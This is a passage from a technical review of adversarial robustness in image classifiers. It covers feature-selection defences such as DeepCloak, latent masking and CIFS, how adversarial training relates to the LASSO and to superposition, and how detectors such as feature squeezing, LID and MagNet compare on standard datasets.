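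On six public datasets, with 50 inputs each, the adversarial version was only 0.7 to 1.9 points more accurate than LassoNet. Another test used handwritten digits whose colour is related to the label in the training data but is an unreliable guide to it in the test data. Accuracy on the test digits was 47.3% with LassoNet and 51.7% with the adversarial version, a gain no larger than the variation between runs (±4.9 points for LassoNet and ±2.7 for the adversarial version).

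The selection also became somewhat more repeatable. The Jaccard index, which divides the number of inputs that two runs share by the number that at least one of them selected, rose from 0.456 to 0.519. If both runs select equally many inputs, the share of each run's inputs that the other also selected rose from about 63% to 68%.

These experiments test whether the selection is stable and whether accuracy holds up when the data shifts, but they do not include an attack on the finished network. The colour shift follows a rule fixed in advance, whereas an attacker would look for the most damaging change to each image. The single-step changes used in training may provide some resistance to such an attacker, but the paper reports no measurement of this.

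### Masking the hidden units that change most

Selecting pixels only makes sense if every image has the same layout. Otherwise, as Lemhadri and colleagues point out, a given pixel has a different meaning in each image. They suggest selecting a network's learned pattern detectors instead. Researchers studying robustness have mostly selected features in the last hidden layer. The final linear layer combines the activations of these features into a score for each class.

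The idea behind Wang and colleagues' theorem is that unnecessary features make a classifier vulnerable. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2017) applied that idea to this layer in *DeepCloak*. They made an adversarial version of each training image, added up how much each unit's activation changed over all the images, and permanently set the units with the largest totals to zero. The network needs no retraining.

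The main test used CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. Masking 1% of a network's 256 units, which is two or three of them, raised accuracy under attack by the fast gradient sign method from 29.6% to 39.2%. Accuracy on clean images fell from 94.3% to 93.7%. Masking more units raised accuracy under attack to at most 42.3%. Three other networks, one of them trained on MNIST, gained only 2.5 to 4.5 points under attack, even with up to 10% of their units masked.

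DeepCloak's selection rule doesn't account for a unit's weight in the final layer. If an attack changes one unit by 5 and its weight is 0.1, the class score changes by 0.5. If it changes another unit by 1 and the weight is 2, the score changes by 2. DeepCloak would mask the first unit, although the second has a larger effect on the score.

The attack was also weak. It took a single step, and Gao and colleagues appear to have tested every mask on the same altered images rather than adapting the attack to each mask. An attacker who knows the mask can follow the gradient of the masked network. A 20-step attack usually does far more damage than a single-step attack to a network without adversarial training. In *CIFS*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that a 20-step attack reduced such a network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%. With adversarial training alone, the same type of network kept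 55.1% accuracy under the single-step attack. The networks and perturbation budgets differ from those in the DeepCloak test, but the comparison gives little reason to prefer masking.

### A separate mask for each image

The activations that change under attack may differ between images. In *Less is More*, Ozfatura, Hameed and colleagues (2021) therefore chose a new mask for each image, a method they call latent masking. Like most later work on hidden features, the method also uses adversarial training.

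In Ozfatura and colleagues' first experiment, an "oracle" compares each attacked image with its clean original and masks the 50 activations that differ most. A network trained and tested with these masks correctly classified 81.6% of attacked CIFAR-10 images, almost the same as its 83.2% on clean images. Adversarial training alone gave 47.3% on attacked images and 84.7% on clean ones. The masks had to be present in both training and testing. When they were added at test time to a network trained without them, its accuracy on attacked images fell to 39.3%.

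A real defender wouldn't have the clean original, and could simply classify it if they did. The masks may also reveal the true label. The attack pushes an image away from its true label, so which activations change most depends partly on that label, and the network could learn to predict the label from the pattern of zeros. This might explain why, with a different training setting, accuracy reached 89% on both clean and attacked images, which is higher than adversarial training alone achieved on clean images.

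The practical version creates a substitute for the clean original. It changes the image it receives in ten small steps to reduce the total activation in the last hidden layer, altering each pixel by at most 8/255 of the full brightness range. This should suppress the false activations that attacks are thought to create. It then masks the 50 activations that differ most between the received image and the substitute. Under a 20-step attack, this version was 63.4% accurate, compared with 47.3% for adversarial training alone, and it lost 2.5 points of accuracy on clean images. A simpler variant, which classifies the substitute directly, reached 54.6%.

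The gains were smaller on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. Accuracy under attack rose from 23.9% to 28.6% with masking and to 29.3% with the simpler variant.

Doubling the attack to 40 steps barely changed these results, but extra steps help little if the attack follows the wrong gradient. The mask depends on the image through ten further steps, each of which uses only the sign of a gradient. The sign is constant except where it flips, so it provides no useful gradient for an attack. An adaptive attacker would approximate those ten steps or work around them. Ozfatura and colleagues report no such attack, so 63.4% is best read as an upper estimate.

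Later summaries can make latent masking look more practical than it is. Meymani and Razavi-Far (2026) credit it with substantial gains in robustness, but the version they describe compares activations before and after an attack, so it needs the clean original input.

### Scaling channels by their relevance

A convolutional network applies the same pattern detectors across an image, and a channel is the set of activations that one detector produces at different positions. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2021) found that adversarial images activate channels more strongly and more evenly than clean images do. Adversarial training corrects the strength but not the evenness. Their method, CAS, therefore suppresses redundant channels during adversarial training, using small extra classifiers to estimate each channel's importance.

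Yan and colleagues looked at which channels remained too active after adversarial training. Many of them counted against the correct class. Their method, channel-wise importance-based feature selection (CIFS), adjusts the channels of a layer in three steps:

1. A small extra network, called a probe, predicts the class from the layer's activations.
2. The gradient of the sum of the probe's two highest class scores gives each channel a relevance, which is positive if the channel supports those classes and negative if it counts against them.
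3. A function converts each relevance into a multiplier that is never negative, and the network multiplies the channel by it.

The most successful function was the softmax, which takes the exponential of each relevance and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. Relevances of 2, 0 and −1 become multipliers of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the network relies mainly on a few relevant channels. Accuracy under a 20-step attack was 51.2% with the softmax, compared with 49.9% for a function that acts almost like an on-off switch and 46.6% without CIFS.

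The probe uses its top two classes because its top prediction is often wrong under attack. An adversarially trained network ranked the correct class first for only 46.6% of attacked images, but in the top two for 71.7%. When CIFS used only the top class, any attack that fooled the probe also fooled the whole network, and accuracy was 47.2%.

The probes train together with the main network on adversarial inputs. This adds little computation, lengthening one pass through the training data from 166 to 172 seconds. *Improving robustness of convolutional neural networks using element-wise activation scaling* (2023) applies the same approach more finely, scaling individual activations instead of whole channels.

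CAS and CIFS give an attacker a second target, because their extra classifiers help decide what the rest of the network receives. Yan and colleagues therefore used an attack that combines the errors of the final prediction and the extra classifiers. They tried several proportions of the two, including attacks on the extra classifiers alone, and reported the lowest accuracy among them. CAS usually improved robustness but failed when the attack concentrated on its extra classifiers. Its lowest accuracy was slightly below that of adversarial training alone, on both CIFAR-10 and a dataset of house-number photos.

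Yan and colleagues were promoting a rival method, CIFS, so they had an interest in showing that CAS was weak. Still, one successful attack disproves a claim of robustness, whoever carries it out. Their favourable result for CIFS needs more caution, because a defence that withstands its designers' attacks may still fail against someone else's.

### The gain over adversarial training alone

Each pair of figures in the table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, first on clean images and then under attack. Every comparison network except DeepCloak's had adversarial training.

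| Method | Attack | With selection | Without selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCloak, 1% of units masked | one step | 93.7%, 39.2% | 94.3%, 29.6% |
| Latent masking without the clean original | 20 steps, no adaptive attack reported | 82.2%, 63.4% | 84.7%, 47.3% |
| CAS | 100 steps, adaptive | 86.7%, 43.2% | 84.6%, 44.7% |
| CIFS | 100 steps, adaptive | 83.9%, 48.7% | 84.6%, 44.7% |

The largest gain comes from latent masking. Ozfatura and colleagues compare their 63.4% with the 51.2% that Yan and colleagues reported for CIFS, but the CIFS figure comes from an attack designed to exploit the probes, so the two methods have not undergone equally demanding tests.

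Part of the gain from CIFS also depends on when training stops. Adversarially trained networks can overfit, becoming less robust on new images while still improving on the training data. In Yan and colleagues' experiment, the ordinary network's accuracy under a 20-step attack peaked at 50.6% after about 75 passes through the data, then fell to 46.6% by the end of training at 120 passes. CIFS avoided most of this decline and finished at 51.2%. Stopping ordinary adversarial training at its peak would therefore come within a percentage point of CIFS's final accuracy without any feature selection, although CIFS may itself have peaked slightly higher.

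Early stopping also halves the gain from latent masking on CIFAR-100, which fell from 4.7 points to 2.4 when Ozfatura and colleagues used the network that did best on held-out data. The gain on CIFAR-10 remained at nearly 18 points, so the main doubt there is still the lack of an adaptive attack. Yan and colleagues suggest that CIFS limits overfitting by switching off redundant channels. If so, much of its benefit comes from helping the network generalise, which is one of the ordinary reasons for selecting features.

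## Does training against attacks select features by itself?

LassoNet and the masking methods select features because their designers built in a way to do it. Adversarial training has nothing of the kind, but it may have a similar effect, because a feature that an attacker can easily change is of little use on attacked inputs. Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average loss L over inputs x with labels y. Adversarial training replaces each input with its worst version within the perturbation budget:

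minimise over θ the average of [max L(θ; x + δ, y) over all changes δ of size at most ε]

For a deep network, developers can only approximate the inner maximum, usually with projected gradient descent, and must search for new attacks as the parameters change. For linear regression, the inner maximum has an exact formula, which includes the same L1 norm of the coefficients that the LASSO penalises.

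### The penalty inside the worst case

Suppose a linear model predicts w·x for a target y, and the attacker may move every input variable by up to ε (an L∞ attack). As with a linear classifier, moving every variable by the full ε can shift the prediction by up to ε‖w‖₁, or ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The attacker pushes the prediction further from the target, so:

max (y − w·(x + δ))² = (|y − w·x| + ε‖w‖₁)²

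With weights of 2 and −1, an error of 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the attack adds 0.3 to the error, and the squared error rises from 0.25 to 0.64.

If r is the error without an attack, the right-hand side expands to r² + 2ε|r|‖w‖₁ + ε²‖w‖₁². The middle term resembles the LASSO's penalty, except that it grows with the size of the error.

This sets some weights to zero because giving a feature even a small weight can raise the loss. If a model uses no features and feature j is then given a small positive weight t, the average loss changes by about 2t × (ε × average of |y| − average of xⱼy). The weight lowers the loss only if the average of xⱼy is more than ε times the average of |y|. If the targets are 1 and −1, the feature's average shift towards the label must exceed ε, the most the attacker can change the feature. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained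 linear regression*, prove that a model with every weight at zero is optimal exactly when no feature passes this test with either a positive or a negative weight.

They also prove that adversarial training can give the same solution as the LASSO. If all the targets are positive, every feature averages zero over the training data, and the weights are too small for any prediction to exceed its target, then no error is negative. The errors average to the mean target because the predictions average to zero. The middle term therefore becomes a constant times ‖w‖₁, and the solution matches the LASSO's for some λ, although no simple formula converts ε into λ. On data from 442 diabetes patients with ten variables each, the two methods produced almost indistinguishable weights as the strength of the penalty varied. Demontis and colleagues relied on a similar equivalence for SVMs.

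Adversarial training and the LASSO differ when there are more features than samples, so that many sets of weights fit the training data exactly. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that for every ε up to a threshold, adversarial training picks the exact fit with the smallest L1 norm, whereas the LASSO only approaches this solution as λ shrinks to zero. Strengthening the simulated attacker within that range therefore doesn't change which features are selected. Once ε passes the threshold, the model abruptly stops fitting the data exactly.

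A practical advantage of adversarial training over the LASSO is that a good ε does not depend on how noisy the targets are, while a good λ does. But Ribeiro and colleagues leave open whether adversarial training selects the features that generated the data. Against an L2 attack, the penalty uses the L2 norm of the weights instead, and the result resembles ridge regression, which removes no features.

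### A hundred weak features

Classification shows more clearly why a robust model may have to give up useful information. Suppose that 100 independent features each have a mean of 0.1 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 1. Each feature alone predicts the right label 54% of the time. Their sum has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 10, so it is right 84% of the time. An attacker who shifts every feature by 0.2 against the label changes the mean of the sum to −10, and accuracy falls to 16%.

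Now add one strong feature with a mean of 1 and the same standard deviation.

| Features used | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 100 weak | 84% | 16% |
| 1 strong | 84% | 79% |
| all 101, weighted for clean data | 92% | 44% |

On clean data, the best weights are proportional to the means, so the strong feature gets ten times the weight of each weak one. Under the attack, the best weight for a feature with mean m is proportional to max(0, m − ε). The LASSO shrinks the weights of uncorrelated features in the same way. With ε = 0.2, the weak features get zero weight. With ε = 0.05, they stay in the model, but the strong feature gets 19 times the weight of each weak one.

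An L2 attack of size ρ lowers the score by ρ times the L2 norm of the weights, however the weight is distributed across features. In this example, the best weights are therefore the same as without an attack, and adversarial training drops no features. Whether it drops any depends on the attacker, as does the answer in the dispute over sparse models.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, by Ilyas and colleagues, extends this reasoning to neural networks. A feature there is any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, so it may be a hidden activation or a combination of many pixels. With labels of 1 and −1, the definitions are:

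- A feature is ρ-useful if the average of y·f(x) is at least ρ, for some ρ above zero.
- A useful feature is γ-robustly useful if the average of y·f(x + δ) is still at least γ, for some γ above zero, after the attacker has chosen the worst permitted δ for each input.
- A useful, non-robust feature is useful but not γ-robustly useful for any γ of zero or more.

The sum of the 100 weak features is also a feature under this definition. It is exactly as useful as the strong feature, but the attack reverses its connection with the label.

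Ilyas and colleagues tested whether ordinary training would produce a robust network if only robust features were useful. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they picked another image at random and altered it in 1,000 steps until it produced similar activations in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained, robust network. They gave the altered image the first image's label. Anything in the random image that the robust network doesn't use should be unrelated to that label. They then trained a new network on the altered images in the ordinary way, and repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the robust one. The attacks had L2 budgets of 0.25 and 0.5.

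| How they trained the network | No attack | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary training, images matched to the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary training, images matched to the ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |

Changing only the training data made an ordinary network much more robust, so its vulnerability comes partly from the data. But under the larger attack budget, its accuracy was less than a third of the adversarially trained network's. Adversarial training had also already selected the features, since the altered images preserve whatever features the robust network uses.

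In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tested whether non-robust features are useful by themselves. They changed each image slightly so that an ordinary network predicted a different class, and then labelled the image with that class. An image that people would still recognise as a dog might be labelled a cat. A new network trained only on these images classified 63.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly when the new classes were random, and 43.7% when every image of a given class received the same wrong label. In the second version, a network that relied on robust features would learn to call dogs cats and would get almost every test image wrong. The small changes must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real images of the new class.

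### The replies

The online journal Distill published several comments on these experiments in 2019. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) pointed out that the small changes might also push robust features slightly towards the new label, and that a network could learn from this leakage. Leakage can account for a small amount of accuracy when the new labels are random. Ilyas and colleagues replied that the version with fixed wrong labels controls for leakage, because the robust features there point to the wrong class.

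The definition of a non-robust feature may also be too broad. Ilyas and colleagues, citing *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019), acknowledge that it allows a mixture of a useful robust feature and a useless non-robust one. Suppose a feature adds the strong feature from the example to a large multiple of a pixel that carries no information about the label. The mixture predicts the label on clean data, but an attacker can reverse its prediction by changing the pixel. Ilyas and colleagues argue that such mixtures cannot explain their results, because a network trained on changes to useless pixels would fail on real images.

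Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial inputs that do not fool other networks and from which a new network learns nothing useful. These inputs exploit peculiarities of one trained network rather than patterns in the data. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, since they claim only that non-robust features are one cause of vulnerability. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) still separates inputs that exploit non-robust features from inputs like Nakkiran's, which it calls "adversarial bugs". Feature selection offers no obvious protection against these bugs, because a network could drop every non-robust feature and still have peculiarities in its weights that an attacker can exploit.

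A network may also be unable to drop a non-robust feature without losing part of a robust one. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small but highly predictive parts of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers. If so, these features are not separate from robust features the way the weak features are from the strong one.

### Features that share neurons

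A rival explanation locates the weakness in how the network stores its features. The number of features a network represents can exceed the number of units in a layer if each feature is a direction in the space of the layer's activations and the directions overlap slightly. Researchers call this superposition. It works well as long as few features are active at once. If feature i has strength aᵢ and a direction vᵢ of length 1, reading off feature j gives:

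aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ·vⱼ), summed over the other features

Interference is the sum of what other active features add to a feature's reading. Suppose a feature overlaps with 100 others by 0.05 each. If three of them are active at strength 1 on a clean image, they add 0.15 to its reading, and the network can learn to ignore readings that small. An attacker who raises all 100 by only 0.1 each adds 0.5 to the reading.

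Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this with a toy network that compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstructs them. Making the features active less often led the network to store more of them. The network also generally became easier to attack, although its vulnerability dipped when features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training, in turn, reduced the number of features per hidden unit, and features overlapped about twice as much on average in the ordinary networks as in the robust ones.

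Gorton and Lewis could not control superposition in a real network, so they tested only whether adversarial training reduces it. They trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary, on several versions of the image classifier ResNet18. The more robust the classifier, the more accurately the autoencoders could reconstruct its activations with a given number of features, which they take as a sign of less superposition. In the last stage of the network, attacks with projected gradient descent also raised the average number of active dictionary features from 126 to 351, while single-step attacks raised it only to 128. Better reconstruction is indirect evidence of less superposition, because it would also occur if the robust classifier represented less about each image.

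Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) ran a more precise test in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. In their artificial task, each input counts as evidence for one class and the correct label is the class with the most evidence, so they can check whether an attack has changed the true label. When the network had fewer hidden units than classes, they could predict the best attack from the overlaps between features, and projected gradient descent found attacks in nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means identical directions). When the network had one hidden unit per class, none of 1,000 attack attempts succeeded.

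This shows that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but not that it is the main cause in practice, because the task contained no non-robust features that could have provided another explanation. Stevinson and colleagues themselves describe superposition as a sufficient but not necessary cause.

They also trained image classifiers with a narrow layer before the output and measured how well overlap between classes predicted an attack's side effects on the scores of classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two units, but only 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. Strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights, had a similar effect. It reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. Overlap between classes therefore explains little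 about attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier with enough dimensions for its ten classes, though features in earlier layers may still overlap.

The explanations disagree about what makes a feature non-robust. Ilyas and colleagues judge a feature by how well it still predicts the label after an attacker changes the input. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature could be robust in a network that gives it its own direction and fragile in one where it overlaps with others. If so, a network could become more robust by rearranging its features without dropping any.

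### Whether adversarial training drops the non-robust ones

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) tried to connect the two explanations using the same toy network as Gorton and Lewis. Elimadi made 30 of the 100 features strong by multiplying their values by 6, and the other 70 weak by multiplying theirs by 0.2. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity tested. Ordinary training dropped no features at two of those levels. Elimadi concludes that adversarial training reduces superposition because it leaves fewer features to store.

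Training did select features, but the experiment made this almost inevitable. The attack's budget was 10% of the average size of an input, which depends mostly on the strong features. That budget was more than four times the largest value a weak feature could take, so the attacker could completely overwrite any weak feature. The toy network also had to reconstruct its inputs rather than classify them, and leaving out the weak features added very little to its error.

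Evidence from other networks is mixed. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) used the activations of sparse autoencoders to estimate how many features a network represents. Adversarial training reduced this number when the task was hard for the size of the network, but could increase it on simple tasks.

In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) continued training two copies of the language model GPT-2 Small on the same text, one of them with attacks on the numbers that represent each word. Both remained over 99% accurate at identifying who receives something in a sentence, such as which of two named people gets a drink. At the relevant words, 1,612 dictionary features were active in the ordinary copy and 1,196 in the copy trained with attacks, a drop of 26%.

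Elimadi also counted the connections between the model's components needed to reproduce this behaviour. To recover 90% of it, the robust copy needed 1,000 connections and the ordinary copy needed 4,000. To recover 70%, the ordinary copy needed 512 and the robust copy needed 1,000. The robust copy was therefore simpler by some measures but not all.

### Reweighting and relearning

"Selection" describes the linear case well, because the features are fixed and training can only change their weights. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is always a multiple of the weight vector w, so a zero weight removes a feature for every input. For a deep network and a small attack budget ε, the worst-case loss is roughly the ordinary loss plus ε times the L1 norm of this gradient. The penalty resembles the linear one, but a network's gradient changes from image to image, and a pixel that has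 no influence on one photograph may have a large influence on the next. The penalty is therefore no reason to expect the network to ignore any pixel altogether.

Hidden features may also lose influence without disappearing. Ilyas and colleagues analyse a classifier that learns the mean and variance of each feature in two classes, and they derive how training against an L2 attack changes it. The means stay the same, but each variance σ² becomes:

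σ²/2 + 1/λ + √(σ²/λ + σ⁴/4)

Here λ is a constant that gets smaller as the attack gets stronger, and the classifier weights each feature by its mean divided by this variance. Suppose one feature has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, and a second has a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.01. They separate the classes equally well, but a much smaller change reverses the second. Ordinary training gives them weights of 1 and 10. With λ = 10, the weights become about 0.84 and 0.73. A feature's average contribution to the decision is its weight times its mean, so the two features contribute equally under ordinary training (1 × 1 and 10 × 0.1). With λ = 10, the second contributes less than a tenth as much as the first (0.073 against 0.84), but under this formula its weight never reaches zero.

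Experiments on image networks also suggest that adversarial training only partly selects features. Even after adversarial training, Yan and colleagues found overactive channels that counted against the correct class.

A network can also change what its features respond to. A detector for whiskers might start responding to the whole face of a cat, which a small change to the image is less likely to disguise. Counting features before and after training cannot distinguish this from dropping one feature and learning another. Elimadi's comparison of the two copies of GPT-2 has this limitation because it uses a separate dictionary for each copy. A single dictionary trained on the activations of both would help show which features disappeared and which only changed in strength.

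## How do detectors tell adversarial inputs from clean ones?

A detector leaves the classifier unchanged and looks for a measurable difference between adversarial and clean inputs. Some detectors check whether the prediction stays the same after a harmless change to the input. Others check whether the input, or the hidden activations it produces, resembles the training data. A "feature" is a hidden activation in most of these methods, but in feature squeezing it is a detail of the input image, such as a pixel's exact brightness.

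### Simplifying the input

Feature squeezing applies the idea of surplus features to the detail in an image. A greyscale pixel has 256 possible values, although people can read a handwritten digit in pure black and white. Feature selection would discard the surplus for good, whereas Xu and colleagues remove it only from a copy and use the change in the classifier's prediction as a score. If g(x) is the list of class probabilities for image x, the score is the L1 distance between the two lists:

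score = ‖g(x) − g(squeezed x)‖₁

Suppose the predictions are (0.9, 0.1) for the original and (0.2, 0.8) for the copy. Each probability differs by 0.7, so the score is 1.4. The score is 0 if the predictions are identical and 2 if each gives probability 1 to a different class.

Xu and colleagues used three ways of squeezing an image:

- Reducing the bit depth rounds each pixel to one of a few levels. With 2 bits the levels are 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1, so a pixel of 0.40 becomes 0.33, and so does one that an attacker has raised to 0.45.
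- Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it.
- Non-local smoothing averages each patch of the image with similar patches elsewhere in it.

Rounding pixel values and median smoothing work against different attacks. On MNIST, rounding every pixel to black or white restored the correct label for all images altered by the L∞ version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest successful change. It restored none of those altered by the L0 version, because rounding doesn't undo a change from black to white. Median smoothing removes isolated altered pixels like these. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy under four L0 attacks from 0% to between 76% and 88%.

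An operator does not know which attack to expect, so the detector applies several squeezers and keeps the highest score. This can produce more false alarms, because a clean image has to pass every comparison.

Squeezing would be a poor defence if the detector didn't compare the classifier's outputs before and after it. An attacker could send an image whose pixels are all 0.49 or 0.51, which looks plain grey, and rounding would turn it into any black-and-white picture the attacker chose. But the classifier would probably label the grey image and the rounded one differently, so the comparison would expose the attack.

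### Attacks that survive squeezing

With the threshold set to flag at most 5% of clean training images, the best combinations of squeezers detected 98.2% of successful attacks on MNIST, 84.5% on CIFAR-10 and 85.9% on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. None of these attacks was designed to evade the detector, and *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a 2019 review, reports the results with the same qualification.

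The detection threshold was 0.003 for MNIST and 1.14 for CIFAR-10, so a score of 1 would raise an alarm on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10. The thresholds differed because squeezing hardly affects the prediction for a clean MNIST digit but often changes the prediction for a small CIFAR-10 photograph. Median smoothing alone lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 94.8% to 89.3%.

The detector also does much worse on some attacks than its overall rates suggest. On CIFAR-10, it caught only 21% of successful fast gradient sign method attacks. Squeezing often left the wrong prediction in place, and after median smoothing the classifier labelled only 38% of these images correctly. Feature squeezing relies on adversarial predictions changing more than clean ones when the image is squeezed, so it misses any attack that fools the classifier on both the original and squeezed images.

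### Distance from the training data

A second approach assumes that an attack pushes hidden activations to values that clean inputs rarely produce. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) reviews three common ways to measure this. Below, h(x) is the list of activations that input x produces in a chosen layer.

Kernel density measures how crowded the surroundings of h(x) are. For n training inputs xᵢ from the predicted class, it is:

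density = (1/n) Σ exp(−‖h(x) − h(xᵢ)‖² / σ²)

The constant σ sets how quickly a training input's contribution fades with distance. If σ is 1, a training input at distance 0.5 contributes 0.78 to the sum and one at distance 2 contributes 0.02. A low density suggests that the input is adversarial. Xu and colleagues object that this method detects only adversarial inputs that are far from the legitimate data.

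Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. If points are spread evenly over a flat surface, doubling the radius of a circle multiplies the number of points inside it by four. In a three-dimensional space, doubling the radius of a sphere multiplies the number by eight. Given the distances r₁ to r_k from an input to its k nearest neighbours, the usual estimate is:

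LID = −1 / [(1/k) Σ ln(rᵢ/r_k)]

Neighbours at distances 0.5, 0.8 and 1 give an estimate of 3.3 dimensions. Neighbours at 0.8, 0.9 and 1 give 9.1, because in a space with many dimensions most neighbours lie near the outer edge. The method assumes that adversarial inputs lie in regions where the data spread out in more directions, and so have higher estimates.

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far h(x) is from the nearest class average, allowing for how much the activations normally vary:

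M(x) = smallest value over classes c of (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

Here μ_c is the average for class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the activations vary and how they vary together. Suppose two uncorrelated units have variances of 4 and 0.25. An input that differs from the average by 2 in only the first unit scores 2²/4 = 1, which is unremarkable, while one that differs by 2 in only the second scores 2²/0.25 = 16, although both are the same straight-line distance from the average. This method assumes that the activations in each class roughly follow a normal distribution.

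### Uncertainty and reconstruction

Another sign of an attack may be that the network's prediction depends on a few units. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units, normally during training to help a network generalise. A detector can leave dropout on during use, repeat the prediction several times and measure how much the results vary. If the probability of the predicted class is 0.9, 0.8 and 1.0 in three runs, the variance is 0.007. If it is 0.9, 0.2 and 0.4, the variance is 0.087, or 13 times as high. Aldahdooh and colleagues suspect that this method can fail on more complex images, where adversarial inputs seemed to produce less uncertainty than clean ones.

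MagNet uses autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input, and trains them only on clean images. They should reproduce a clean image well and an attacker's noise badly, so MagNet flags images with a large reconstruction error. It can also compare the classifier's predictions for an image and its reconstruction, much as feature squeezing does.

Reconstruction error is a weak signal if it is already large for clean images. Suppose an autoencoder misses each pixel of a clean photograph by 0.03, and an attacker changes every pixel by 0.031, about 8/255 of the full brightness range. If the autoencoder reproduces none of this change, the change adds to the original error at half the pixels and nearly cancels it at the other half. The average error becomes (0.061 + 0.001)/2 = 0.031, almost the same as for the clean photograph. On MNIST, attackers are typically allowed much larger changes.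 A change of 0.25 per pixel would raise the average error from 0.03 to 0.25.

### Detectors trained on attacks

A designer can also generate adversarial inputs and train a classifier to separate them from clean ones. The classifier may be an independent network that takes the image as input, a branch attached to one of the original network's middle layers, or an extra "adversarial" class in the original network. Xu and colleagues point out that the extra class lowers accuracy on clean inputs, while a branch does not change the original weights.

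A detector can learn any difference between the clean and adversarial examples in its training data, including a peculiarity of the attack used to generate the adversarial ones. Aldahdooh and colleagues tested a detector based on natural scene statistics (NSS), which computes 18 numbers that describe the local contrast in an image. They trained it on attacks by projected gradient descent. On MNIST, it caught every L∞ attack of this type but only 0.01% of attacks by JSMA, a method that changes a few pixels by large amounts. This is probably because an L∞ attack disturbs the contrast across the whole image, whereas JSMA leaves most of the image untouched. On CIFAR-10, the detector did worse than random flagging on the weakest L1 attacks, catching 5.3% of them while flagging 6.6% of clean images.

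A detector can fail even if the attack method stays the same. Aldahdooh and colleagues also trained detectors based on LID and on a combination of density and dropout uncertainty, using attacks computed on the protected network. They then tested them on attacks computed on a substitute network, which for CIFAR-10 differed only by one added dropout layer. The table shows how often each detector caught successful projected gradient descent attacks with an L∞ budget of 8/255.

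| Detector | Attack computed on the protected network | Attack computed on a substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Density and uncertainty | 92% | 2% |
| LID | 94% | 3% |
| NSS | 57% | 51% |

The transferred images still fooled the classifier, but their densities and uncertainties were much closer to those of clean images. NSS's detection performance fell only slightly because it measures the image itself, where the two attacks leave similar traces. Detectors that read activations had learnt how an attack affects one particular network.

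### Eight detectors on four datasets

Aldahdooh and colleagues compared eight detectors on MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Tiny ImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes). Their attackers knew nothing about the detectors. Besides those already described, they tested three that learn from clean data:

- Deep neural rejection (DNR) trains extra classifiers on several layers and rejects an input if their combined confidence is low.
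- SFAD, which Aldahdooh and colleagues designed, combines confidence, uncertainty and disagreement with the original classifier.
- Neural-network invariant checking (NIC) learns which activations are normal in each layer and how one layer's activations normally lead to the next layer's.

The table gives the average detection rate over 17 to 19 white-box attacks, with the false positive rate in brackets. All figures are percentages.

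| Detector | Trained on | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density and uncertainty | the attack under test | 53 (2) | 46 (4) | 49 (9) | 31 (2) |
| LID | the attack under test | 76 (1) | 67 (10) | 59 (11) | 46 (8) |
| NSS | projected gradient descent | 77 (0) | 48 (7) | 54 (0.5) | 45 (22) |
| Feature squeezing | clean images | 95 (5) | 44 (5) | 35 (5) | 29 (5) |
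| MagNet | clean images | 79 (0.2) | 10 (0.8) | 40 (0.5) | 1 (0.9) |
| DNR | clean images | 67 (10) | 27 (10) | 34 (10) | not tested |
| SFAD | clean images | 90 (11) | 52 (11) | 50 (11) | 35 (16) |
| NIC | clean images | 100 (10) | 79 (10) | 86 (10) | 100 (10) |

The detection rates are not directly comparable because NIC raised more than ten times as many false alarms as MagNet on every dataset, and the first two detectors had been given examples of the exact attack they faced. Those two detectors still missed many attacks, which is a poor result given that advantage. MagNet normally also passes each image through an autoencoder before classifying it, so its detection rate understates the whole system's protection.

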